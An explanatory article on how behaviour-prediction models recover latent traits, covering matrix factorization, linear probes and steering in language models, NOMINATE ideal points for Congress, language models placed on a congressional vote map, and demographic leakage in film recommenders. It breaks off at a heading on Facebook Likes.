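# Why models trained to predict behaviour recover human traits

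## How predicting behaviour places people on axes

Many statistical models predict what people will do from what they and others have already done. Political scientists predict a legislator's vote from other votes, and a language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Researchers often train such models without any labels for politics, sex, age or personality. Yet the numbers inside the fitted model often place people, or the things people chose, along a line that closely resembles one of those traits.

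Film ratings make a good first case. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe models that give every film and every viewer a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and infer all of them from the ratings. Nobody has to type in a film's genre. Some of the numbers may nevertheless measure something obvious, such as comedy versus drama or how far a film suits children. (Others may mean nothing that anyone can make out.)

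A latent trait is a property that is missing from the data but can help to predict much of what is in it. If one trait affects hundreds of a person's choices, a model with only a few numbers to describe that person will predict best when one of those numbers tracks the trait. A very small table can show this.

### Four people and four questions

A behaviour matrix is a table with one row per person and one column per item. Each cell holds that person's vote, rating or choice on that item. In this example, four people answer four questions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

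| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first three columns are identical. The fourth is unrelated to them, since one of the two people who said yes to question 1 also said yes to question 4, and so did one of the two who said no to question 1.

Matrix factorization approximates such a table by giving each person and each item a short list of numbers. It predicts a cell by multiplying each of the person's numbers by the item's matching number and adding the products. With one number each, A and B get +1, C and D get −1, questions 1 to 3 get +1, and question 4 gets 0. The products match the first three columns exactly but are 0 throughout the fourth. A second number corrects the fourth column if A and C get +1, B and D get −1, question 4 gets 1,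 and the other questions get 0. All sixteen predictions are then correct. Each set of numbers orders the people along a line, or axis.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds axes like these for any complete table and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. Keeping the first *k* axes gives the smallest total squared error possible with *k* numbers per row and column (UC San Diego lecture slides, *Singular value decomposition*). Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD applied after subtracting each column's average from the table. In the example, every column already averages zero, so the two methods give the same result.

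An axis's share of variance is the variation along it divided by the variation along all axes. The squares of the sixteen cells sum to 16. The first axis, which is the leading axis, accounts for the twelve cells of questions 1 to 3, so its share is 12/16, or 75%. The second axis accounts for the remaining 25%.

Suppose D's answer to question 3 is missing. D said no to questions 1 and 2, which puts D at −1 on the first axis. A, B and C each gave question 3 an answer that matches their own position on that axis, so the question has a weight of +1. The prediction is −1 × +1 = −1, which is correct. If D's answer to question 4 were missing instead, the first axis would predict 0, which is no better than a coin toss. The second axis wouldn't help, because D's position on it can only be worked out from the answer to question 4.

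Researchers also check real models by hiding cells and trying to fill them in. This is called held-out prediction, and it shows whether a model has only memorised its table. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2011), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted a justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case, using methods built to find hidden groups in social networks. Their predictions were more accurate than those of legal experts and of algorithms that used the content of the case.

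Real tables are mostly empty because almost everyone has rated only a small fraction of all films, and ordinary SVD is undefined when cells are missing. Koren and colleagues therefore fit only the known ratings. One common procedure takes a rating *r* and computes the error *e* = *r* − *p*·*q*, where *p* is the viewer's list, *q* is the film's, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as above. It then moves *p* a small step along *e* × *q* and *q* a small step along *e* × *p*, and goes on to the next rating. A penalty on large numbers discourages memorising. The procedure uses no information about what the films are about, but it repeatedly moves the lists of two viewers who like the same films in the same direction, until the lists are close together.

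### Rotation, and why an axis has no name

The meaning of A's position at +1 depends on the subject of the questions. If questions 1 to 3 were about taxes, pensions and trade unions, most readers would call the first axis economic left and right. If they were about prayer, Sunday trading and church schools, readers would call it religiosity. The table and every number computed from it would be the same in both cases. A person names the axis by looking at which items lie at each end.

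Another difficulty is that we can rotate the axes of a fitted model without changing any of its predictions. Here are the positions in the example before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Original axes | Axes after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Questions 1–3 | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
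| Question 4 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Multiplying and adding the numbers in either column gives back all sixteen answers (up to rounding). But the new first axis runs from D, who said no to everything, to A, who said yes to everything, and an analyst might well name it "tendency to agree". Each new axis accounts for 50% of the variation. SVD returns the 75/25 version only because it is designed to make the first axis account for as much variation as possible. That is a sensible rule, but it is not evidence that the people are organised that way.

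Whether the data can determine the rotation of the axes depends on how people are distributed. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, imagine an exam whose two fitted dimensions an analyst hopes to interpret as linguistic and mathematical ability. If both abilities follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, every rotation fits equally well, so the data provide no support for that interpretation over others. If the underlying factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data contain information about where the axes belong. When most people score near zero on each factor and a few score far from it, a plot of the scores shows streaks, and a procedure called Varimax rotates the axes to lie along them. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain. The rotation can therefore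 sometimes be determined from the data, but the analyst still has to decide what to call the axes.

Both problems are as old as the method, which began with test scores. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman tabulated correlations among schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. All were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch and music, and he attributed the pattern to one common factor. He left the question of what that factor was as "a later and very different task", and psychologists have disputed its meaning ever since. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) extended the analysis to any number of factors and pointed out that the correlations determine how many factors are needed but not what they are.

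Thurstone also reported a study by his wife, who gave eleven attitude scales to about 380 university students. One conspicuous factor ran from approval of birth control, easy divorce and communism to approval of the church, prohibition and Sunday observance. He called it radicalism but conceded that "conservatism" and "religion" would be about equally good names, since the most pious students also tended to hold the conservative views. Political scientists still face this problem. Lauderdale and Clark write in *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes* that models using only votes have "identification and labeling problems", which they address by also using the text of court opinions.

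### Embeddings, activations, probes and steering

The pair (1, −1) that stands for B is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a person, a word, a community or anything else. The UC San Diego slides show how to build embeddings of documents in the same way. Factoring a table of how often each word occurs in each document reduces each document from thousands of word counts to a short list of numbers. Documents that use similar words get similar lists. A film model places viewers and films in the same space, so one can see which films lie in a viewer's direction.

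A neural network computes new numbers for each text it processes, whereas an embedding from a factored table stays fixed after the fit. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on. These internal numbers are called activations. Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 activations per layer for every word or word fragment. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fed it 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the activations at the end of the name.

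A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a trait. Researchers take examples whose answer they know, here each person's birth year, and choose the 4,096 weights that bring the sum closest to it. Emneby and colleagues show that the plain least-squares weight on each principal component equals its covariance with the trait divided by its variance, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a chance correlation. Adding a penalty enlarges the divisor, which shrinks such weights. The plain probe had an error of 0.05 on the data used for fitting (guessing the average would score about 1), but 0.38 on held-out names. The penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Even success on held-out data can mislead if those data share a quirk with the training set. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models,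 gives the example of a probe for the target object's position that instead tracks a red mug, because the mug was the only target in its data.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. The researcher adds or removes the direction, lets the network finish its computation and checks whether the output changes. Emneby and colleagues used a similar method. They took the activations for one person, say from the 1920s, and replaced the component along a probe's direction with the value for someone from the 1980s. With the penalised probe's direction, the model's predicted decade shifted towards the second person's, and the squared error against that decade fell from 13.7 to 7.1. With the plain probe's direction, the error stayed at 13.7. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model making true-or-false judgements, where the features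 that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

### A leading axis against a decodable trait

"The model represents ideology" can mean that ideology is the leading axis, the direction that accounts for the most variation in the data or the representation. Researchers find this axis by running SVD or PCA without labels and checking what the first component corresponds to. The phrase can also mean that ideology is decodable, so that a simple rule fitted to labelled examples can predict it from the model's numbers, even if ideology accounts for little of the total variation.

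An axis can account for little of the variation and still be perfectly decodable. If the four-person table had 99 identical questions instead of three, and question 4 stayed the same, the axis for question 4 would account for 1% of the variation. A probe that puts all its weight on the second number would still recover every answer to question 4.

Birth year in Llama-2-7B is a similar case. The direction that Emneby and colleagues found with the penalised probe had a variance of 3.83, while the top principal component at the same place in the network had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times as much. Anyone who looked only at the top component would have missed birth year. Yet changing activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answer, so a trait that accounts for little of the variance can still affect behaviour.

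Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured the gap by running the prediction in both directions. They showed image models computer-drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every figure. Reading the twelve position values from the activations of one such model, DINOv3, worked well: the probes accounted for 88% of the variation in position. In reverse, the positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the activations. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because twelve values can only ever account for so much of a representation with hundreds of dimensions. For one of the two drawing styles Kutluozen and colleagues worked out the ceiling, about 61%, and the positions reached roughly a third of it. (The measure is also hard on any trait that a model encodes along a curve.)

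Probes can decode some quantities even from an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a wide enough set of random features allows an accurate linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough. Probes on an untrained copy of DINOv3 did worse, but still recovered 66% of the variation in position after the penalty was tuned. A probe's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network.

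Many traits rank fairly high among the principal components without being near the top. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that PCA on a physics model found a recognisable mix of signal quality and brightness, but only in the tenth component. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that a simple probe on language-model activations performed almost as well when limited to the first 64 components.

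Decoding accuracy and the share of the activations' variation that is accounted for can also move in opposite directions. Kutluozen and colleagues decoded positions from three sizes of DINOv3. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variation that the positions accounted for fell from 0.257 to 0.169. They did not test language models. If the same holds there, a trait could become easier to read from each new model while making up less of what the model represents.

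## Votes in legislatures

Legislatures produce unusually complete behavioural data. Clerks record how each member voted on each roll call (a vote taken by name), and most members vote most of the time. In the table for the US House of Representatives of 1999–2000, which covers 440 members and 1,073 non-unanimous roll calls, about 94% of the cells are filled. Political scientists have fitted models to such tables for decades, and have argued for almost as long about whether the axis these models produce is ideology.

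### From distances to votes

The spatial model of voting treats policies as points on a line, or in a space with a few dimensions. Each legislator has a favourite point, called an ideal point. Each roll call offers two outcomes, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, and a legislator tends to vote for the one nearer their ideal point. Researchers observe only the votes, so they estimate a legislator's ideal point as the position that best predicts that legislator's votes.

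Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, turn this idea into an equation. Call the legislator's ideal point *x*, the yes outcome *y* and the no outcome *n*, all on a single line. Satisfaction with an outcome falls with the square of its distance, and a random term covers everything else that might affect the vote:

satisfaction with yes = −(*x* − *y*)² + noise

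satisfaction with no = −(*x* − *n*)² + other noise

The legislator votes yes if the first is larger. Leaving the noise aside, yes is ahead by (*x* − *n*)² − (*x* − *y*)². Multiplying out the brackets gives 2(*y* − *n*)*x* − (*y*² − *n*²), because the two *x*² terms cancel. If the difference between the noise terms follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(yes) = Φ(β*x* − α), where β = 2(*y* − *n*)/σ and α = (*y*² − *n*²)/σ.

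Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) about 84% and Φ(−1) about 16%. The equation multiplies one number for the legislator by one number for the bill, as matrix factorization does, before subtracting a second number for the bill. Educational testers use the same equation, with *x* as a pupil's ability, α as a question's difficulty and β as how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. (The social network X applies a close relative of it to ratings of fact-checks.)

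Suppose a bill has its yes outcome at 0.5 and its no outcome at −0.3, and σ is 0.5. Then β is 3.2 and α is 0.32. For a legislator at 0.4, β*x* − α = 1.28 − 0.32 = 0.96, and Φ(0.96) gives an 83% chance of a yes vote. A legislator at 0.1, midway between the outcomes, has a 50% chance.

NOMINATE, the older and better-known method, uses a different curve. Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, which appeared as a journal article in 1985, assumed that satisfaction falls away from the ideal point in a bell shape. They reasoned that politicians hardly notice small departures from what they want, react sharply to larger ones, and regard all very distant outcomes as about equally bad. Voteview's *Notes on the NOMINATE Model* (2006) gives a later form of the equation (Voteview is the public archive of congressional votes and NOMINATE scores):

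P(yes) = Φ(*k* × (e^(−*Y*²/2) − e^(−*N*²/2)))

Here *Y* and *N* are the legislator's distances from the yes and no outcomes, and *k* sets the weight of distance relative to noise. *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) estimates *k* at 7.83 for the House. The legislator at 0.4 is 0.1 from the yes outcome and 0.7 from the no outcome, so the two exponential terms are 0.995 and 0.783. Their difference times 7.83 is 1.66, and Φ(1.66) is 95%.

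| Legislator's position | P(yes), Bayesian form | P(yes), NOMINATE form |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 95% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 51% |

The gap in the third row comes mainly from the noise levels chosen here. The last row shows a real difference between the curves, because under NOMINATE someone extremely far from both outcomes hardly cares which one wins. This difference seldom matters in practice, since NOMINATE scores mostly lie between −1 and 1. When Clinton and colleagues fitted both models to House votes from 1999–2000, the two sets of ideal points correlated at 0.996.

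Poole and Rosenthal's program estimated the positions by repeating three steps. It adjusted the shape of the curve with all positions fixed, then the positions of the bills with the legislators fixed, then the positions of the legislators with the bills fixed. Each step made the votes that members had actually cast more probable, and the estimates almost always settled within five rounds. Clinton and colleagues instead sample many plausible sets of positions to measure how certain each position is. They found a 98% probability that Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 1999–2000, but 22 senators had some chance of being the 33rd, a pivotal position when the Senate tries to override a veto. The votes alone don't determine the scale of the line or which end is left, so researchers have to set both, for instance by placing Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1.

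Both methods assume that legislators vote sincerely, for the outcome they prefer, without trading votes or making tactical gestures. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### How much of Congress fits on one line

Clinton and colleagues' one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of the 444,326 votes in the House in 1999–2000, counting a vote as correct if the model gave it a probability above one half. They tested the model on the same votes they had fitted it to, but it had little room to memorise them because there were about 170 votes for every fitted parameter.

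A lopsided roll call is easy to classify, since guessing that everyone sided with the majority gets most votes right. Voteview therefore also reports the share of errors in that guess that the model removes. On a 60–40 vote, the guess gets 40 votes wrong, so a model that gets 10 wrong removes 75% of the errors.

Carroll and colleagues correctly classified 87.8% of House votes and 86.1% of Senate votes from 1789 to 2014 with two axes, removing 64% and 59% of the errors. The result hardly depends on the bell-shaped curve. Optimal Classification, which makes no assumption about the curve, classified 88.0% of 15.7 million votes correctly with two axes, according to Voteview. The first axis accounts for most of this accuracy. Earlier fits to the historical record reached about 83% with one axis and 85% with two.

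The gain of two percentage points is small, but it is an average over two centuries, and in some periods one axis was not enough. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman's *NOMINATE and American Political History* prints the scores of two state delegations in the House of 1935–36, when Congress was passing Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal.

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Massachusetts Democrats | −0.43 to −0.14 | −0.82 to −0.37 |
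| 8 Massachusetts Republicans | 0.26 to 0.63 | −0.91 to −0.38 |
| 7 Mississippi Democrats | −0.18 to −0.02 | 0.84 to 1.05 |

On the first axis, the Mississippi Democrats are closer to the Massachusetts Democrats than to the Republicans. On the second they are far from everyone in the Massachusetts delegation, whatever the party. Everson and colleagues describe the kind of politician behind these numbers: a Southern Democrat who voted for liberal economic programmes and against anti-lynching bills. Carroll and colleagues link the second axis to civil rights for African Americans from the late 1930s to the mid-1970s. (For 1935–36 it may be safer to call it North against South.)

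The second axis then reflected abortion and gun control for a while, because each party had members on both sides of these issues. As those factions shrank, the axis stopped being useful. Voteview Blog's *The Collapse of the Voting Structure* (2017) compares models of the House with one, two and ten axes and finds that their accuracy converged over the preceding twenty years. By 2015, according to Carroll and colleagues, recent Congresses were nearly one-dimensional, with 90% or more of votes classified correctly.

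The meaning of the first axis has also changed over time. In 1851–52, while the Whig party was breaking up over slavery, even two axes accounted for only 75% of the voting. After the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854, according to Voteview Blog, the main axis ran from South to North. The same procedure produced a different leading axis for the same institution because members were dividing over something else.

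### When party discipline looks like ideology

The near-perfect fit of recent years is weaker evidence for an ideological axis than it seems. According to Roll Call's *Vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026), the Senate held 616 votes in 2025 on which a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other. Republicans were unanimous on 429 of them and Democrats on 416, so both parties must have been unanimous on at least 229. Any ranking of senators that puts all the Democrats on one side and all the Republicans on the other fits those votes perfectly, whatever the order within each party. Roll Call found that votes dividing the two parties' majorities made up 85.3% of roll calls in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023.

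In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) simulated legislatures, choosing how many dimensions the members' preferences had and how those preferences were distributed. They then generated votes and scaled them in the usual way. When the parties were polarised, the votes appeared to have fewer dimensions than the preferences had.

A single axis can account for most of the variation in legislators' positions even when the members of each party disagree along two. Suppose members of two equally large parties hold views on two unrelated issues, and positions on each issue have a variance of 1 within each party. If the two parties have the same average positions, each issue accounts for half of the variation. If one party's average is instead +3 on both issues and the other's is −3, the variance is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 along the line joining the two averages and still 1 at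 right angles to it. The leading axis then accounts for 95% of the variation, although the members of each party disagree with one another exactly as much as before. An analysis of either party alone would still find two dimensions.

Party leaders also influence which votes take place. If an issue divides the majority party, its leaders have good reason to keep it off the floor. The issue then never becomes a column in the behaviour matrix, so a model fitted to the votes can't recover the disagreement. Race divided Roosevelt's party in this way, and Everson and colleagues argue that his need for Southern votes led him to accept relief and farm programmes that avoided open conflict over it.

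Pooling many bills also makes the main axis look stronger. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, a study of votes from 1955 to 2008, reports that voting on individual bills usually followed complex patterns, and that the liberal–conservative axis looked more dominant as more votes were included in the analysis. This is what one would expect if each bill raised its own disputes in addition to a common division, since only the common division would add up across bills.

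Clinton and colleagues tried to measure the effect of party directly, in the Senate of 1997–98. They let a bill have an extra pull on the members of one party, regardless of their ideal points. To make the estimates possible, they assumed that this pull was zero on the 257 roll calls with majorities of 65% or more. Of the 277 closer votes, 93 showed a clear party effect, and it was large. Even the smallest clear effects would move a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican, each otherwise undecided, to about a 73% and a 27% chance of voting yes. In the ordinary model, no Democrat's position had overlapped with any Republican's. With the party effect included, the most conservative Democrat, John Breaux, was level with Arlen Specter and James Jeffords, the most liberal Republicans. The parties were still well apart, though less so than before. (The effect need not be pressure from party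 leaders. Activists who lobby only one party could produce it.)

In Westminster systems, the order of members along the axis can be wrong. Spirling and McLean (2007), in *UK OC OK?*, applied Optimal Classification to the modern House of Commons and got misleading rankings, which they attribute to the contest between government and opposition and the resulting tactical voting. For example, a left-wing Labour MP might vote against a Labour government's bill because it is too timid, while Conservatives vote against it because it goes too far. If the MP often votes with Conservatives in this way, the scaling method places the MP nearer to them than loyal Labour moderates are. The leading axis in such a chamber mostly separates support for the government from opposition to it.

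In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2006) scaled roll-call votes from 1979 to 2001 and compared the resulting axes with separate measures of national parties' positions. The main axis matched the left–right division familiar from national politics. A weaker second axis reflected attitudes to European integration, along with government–opposition conflict. The comparison is better evidence of what the axes represent than a label chosen by inspecting the votes, because the party measures did not come from the votes.

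Votes alone do not allow a similar check. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* points out that NOMINATE treats a vote over patronage, or one staged for tactical advantage, the same way as a vote on the size of the welfare state. It quotes the political scientist Frances Lee, who says these methods "cannot distinguish between partisan and ideological conflict".

### What party alone does not explain

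The main reply is that the scores connect votes on very different subjects and votes decades apart. *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) gave each of 11,976 legislators one fixed position for an entire career. It used the 650 people who had served in both chambers to put the House and the Senate on the same scale. The fixed positions correctly classified 87.2% of almost 17 million votes. The separate House and Senate models described above, which let members' positions change over their careers, fitted about equally well.

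This shows that the scores measure something durable, but not what it is, since most members also keep the same party for life. Differences within a party are more informative. *Creating unidimensionality in Congress* (Nyhan, 2009) repeats an example from the journalist Matthew Yglesias. Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe were Republican senators who supported abortion rights, and they were also the two Republicans who seemed most likely to vote for a national health care bill. The two issues are not logically connected, and party membership cannot explain why the same two senators differed from their party on both. A general leaning towards the centre can explain it, but so can the views of voters in Maine, whom both senators represented. An ideal point summarises how someone votes, and private conviction is only one possible reason for those votes.

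A change of role also seems to have moved some senators' scores. Jeffords left the Republicans in May 2001, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate, and his estimated position moved to the left. Clinton and colleagues found an even larger shift in rank for Tom Daschle, who became majority leader as a result of the switch and went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. His opinions are unlikely to have changed that much. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders moderate their voting, perhaps to represent the party better, though they are cautious about generalising from one Congress.

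The first axis in Congress is therefore a real and lasting regularity in behaviour, and part of it holds across issues and within parties. "Ideology" is a fair name for that part. But the axis also reflects party loyalty, the duties of office and the leaders' choice of what to vote on, and we cannot tell from a good fit how much each contributes. Everson and colleagues warn that the scores are not "true values" of anything real.

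### Language models on the congressional map

A language model can also fill in a row of the table. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, collected 1,221 floor votes on legislation since 2007, cast by 1,327 members of Congress. They told 43 language models to pretend to be members of the House, gave them a description of each vote, and asked for "yay", "nay" or "abstain". They used a two-dimensional version of NOMINATE to place 42 of the models on the same map as the legislators.

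The first axis separated Democrats from Republicans almost completely. The language models were to the left of the typical Republican and spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 were among the furthest right, and Llama 3.2 1B was among the furthest left. (Llama 3.2 1B was also the exception to the finding that answers stayed much the same when the options came in a different order, so its position may mean little.)

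Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the second axis as civil rights and social justice, and conclude that the language models are liberal on it. They contradict themselves, because they say that higher scores are more conservative, but also that most of the models both score higher than the Republicans and are on the liberal side of the median Democrat. The label is doubtful in any case, because the civil-rights axis had faded from congressional voting decades before 2007, and a second axis fitted to later votes does not automatically have the same meaning.

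The map shows which legislators a model's answers resemble, but it is not evidence that the model has a left–right axis inside it. Researchers test for that separately by training probes on activations to predict legislators' NOMINATE scores. A model's position also depends heavily on the questions. Aldahoul and colleagues also gave the models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 US voters. The first principal component accounted for 32% of the variation in the answers, and every language model fell on the Democratic side of it. GLM 5 Turbo, one of the most conservative models on the congressional map, was one of the most liberal on the survey questions. One possible reason is that a roll-call vote covers an entire bill, so a model that approves of most bills, whichever party wrote them, would end up somewhere in the middle of the congressional map.

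Three families of models also answered the survey, both as base models trained only to predict text and after post-training as assistants. Most of the base models scored near the political centre, while all three assistants scored close to the average strong Democrat. The base models also mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter did, while the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans.

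## Films, Facebook Likes and life records

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million star ratings for a public contest to improve its predictions. The ratings came from about 500,000 anonymous customers and covered more than 17,000 films. On average, each customer rated only about 1% of the films, whereas legislators vote on almost every bill. Customers also have no party leaders telling them how to rate, so an axis in these data has to come from their tastes or from the way they use a five-star scale.

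### A rating in four parts

Koren and colleagues, whose team won the contest's progress prizes in 2007 and 2008, deal with the use of the scale first. Their model is

predicted rating = average + film's bias + viewer's bias + *p*·*q*

where *p* and *q* are the viewer's and the film's lists of numbers, called factors. The biases are plain offsets. In their example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less than average. Before anyone considers Joe's taste, the prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The last term then adjusts for taste. If Joe's list were (0.8, −0.5) and *Titanic*'s were (−1.0, 0.4), the product would be −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, and the prediction would drop to 2.9.

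A made-up example shows what goes wrong without the biases. One viewer gives three films 5, 4 and 5 stars, and a stricter viewer ranks them identically but gives them 3, 2 and 3. SVD on the raw table returns a first axis that accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squares, but this axis distinguishes the viewers only by how many stars they give. An average of 3.67, viewer biases of +1 and −1, and film biases of +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33 reproduce all six ratings without any factors. No variation is left for a taste axis, which is correct because the two viewers have the same taste.

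Koren and colleagues report that biases account for much of the variation in real ratings, but the remainder has a strong pattern. Rafalab's *Latent Factor Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, subtracts the average and both biases from a set of film ratings and correlates what is left between films. *The Godfather* correlates at 0.84 with its sequel, at 0.49 with *Goodfellas* and at −0.42 with *Sleepless in Seattle*. The factors have to reproduce correlations like these.

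To fit the model, Koren and colleagues look for the biases and factors that make this total as small as possible:

sum over known ratings of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of the squared biases and factors)

The second part penalizes large numbers, and they choose its weight, λ, by how well the model predicts held-out ratings. One way to find the minimum is to alternate between viewers and films, much as Poole and Rosenthal's program alternated between legislators and bills. With the viewers' numbers held fixed, finding the films' numbers is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and so is finding the viewers' numbers with the films' held fixed.

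### The two leading axes at Netflix

Koren and colleagues plotted films by their first two factors. The first axis runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience (*Half Baked*, *Freddy vs. Jason*) to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads (*Sophie's Choice*, *Moonstruck*). The second runs from quirky, critically acclaimed independent films (*Punch-Drunk Love*, *I Heart Huckabees*) to formulaic mainstream ones (*Armageddon*, *Runaway Bride*). *Kill Bill* lies in the corner where lowbrow and independent films meet, *The Sound of Music* in the opposite corner, and *The Wizard of Oz* in the middle.

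Their article also contains a diagram that readers could easily mistake for this result. Koren and colleagues drew it to explain the method and call its dimensions hypothetical. One axis runs from female- to male-oriented films and the other from serious to escapist ones. The diagram also includes invented viewers such as Gus, who would love *Dumb and Dumber* and hate *The Color Purple*. In the real data, the first axis combines these two contrasts, with lowbrow and male-oriented films at one end and serious films with female leads at the other.

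These are the leading axes because the factorization, which used no labels, ranked them first. But they are axes of films, and people who know the films named them. The customers were anonymous, so the plot cannot show whether men prefer the *Half Baked* end. Two axes also leave out a lot. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together on the plot, and only the third factor separates them. Accuracy kept improving as Koren and colleagues added factors, up to 1,500 in the largest models. Even so, a model could win the contest's grand prize with a typical error of 0.86 stars, compared with Netflix's 0.95.

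### Reading sex and age from a recommender

MovieLens, a film-recommendation website, collected its users' sex and age. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018), Resheff, Elazar and colleagues used about a million public MovieLens ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They fitted a standard recommender without the demographic data, then trained a linear probe to predict each user's sex and age group from the factors the recommender had learned for that user.

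| Factors per user | Sex predicted correctly | Age group predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| 20 | 77.6% | 44.2% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% |

The factors leak a modest amount of information about users' sex. At best, the probe makes about a fifth fewer mistakes than guessing that every user is a man. A recommender with ten factors per user reveals nearly as much about sex as one with fifty, which suggests that something related to sex is among the first things such a model needs to represent. But because the probe used all ten factors at once, its success does not show that any single factor separates men from women.

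*Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) cites earlier work that inferred sex from film ratings with close to 80% accuracy, and studies a recommender that chooses which films to ask about to learn a private trait quickly. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 630 people about which genres men and women prefer. Predictions of sex from ratings became more accurate when they also used each user's leaning towards "male" and "female" genres. Ratings therefore seem to reveal sex partly through genre, as one would expect from the first Netflix axis.

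Resheff and colleagues also prove that a recommender must leak a trait when the uncertainty removed by its predictions and the uncertainty removed by knowing the trait add up to more than the total. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to like or dislike a film, which is one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the viewer's age would remove 0.3 bits of it. A recommender whose predictions remove 0.8 bits must then carry some information about age. If its predictions were independent of age, the two together would remove at least 1.1 bits, which is more than the one bit available. The proof does not support the paper's broader conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks any relevant trait. If knowing a trait removes only 0.02 bits, the theorem applies only to a recommender that removes more than 0.98, which is close to perfect prediction, so the measured leak is better evidence than the theorem.

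To remove the information, they trained the probe and the recommender together. At each step, the probe gets better at predicting sex and age, while the user's factors change to improve the recommendations and make the probe less accurate. A constant sets how strongly the training works against the probe. With ten factors per user and a constant of 0.1, the probe's accuracy fell to 71.3% for sex and 34.3% for age, which is no better than guessing.

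It is unclear how much removing this information reduces the recommender's accuracy. Resheff and colleagues set aside the last film each user watched. The ordinary recommender put that film in its top ten for 3.05% of users, compared with 2.88% for the cleaned one. Chance could account for much of this difference, since it amounts to about ten people and a weaker push against the probe gave a worse result (2.76%). With 20 factors per user, the same treatment cut accuracy by about a third, from 3.00% to 2.04%. With 50 factors and a constant of 1, the probe's accuracy for sex rose to 86%, apparently because the training had become unstable.

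A probe can also fail to find information that is still there. Resheff and colleagues note that, after similar training on text, other classifiers could still extract demographic information. They tried several other kinds of classifier on a cleaned ten-factor model, and none did noticeably better than guessing.

Later work moved to neural recommenders. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and Rekabsaz, 2022) presents a recommender designed to remove information about sex while preserving the quality of its recommendations, and tests it on film and music data. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) removes information about sex and age together and reports competitive rankings. If a recommender works almost as well without this information, most of its accuracy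 must come from other differences between people.

### Facebook Likes

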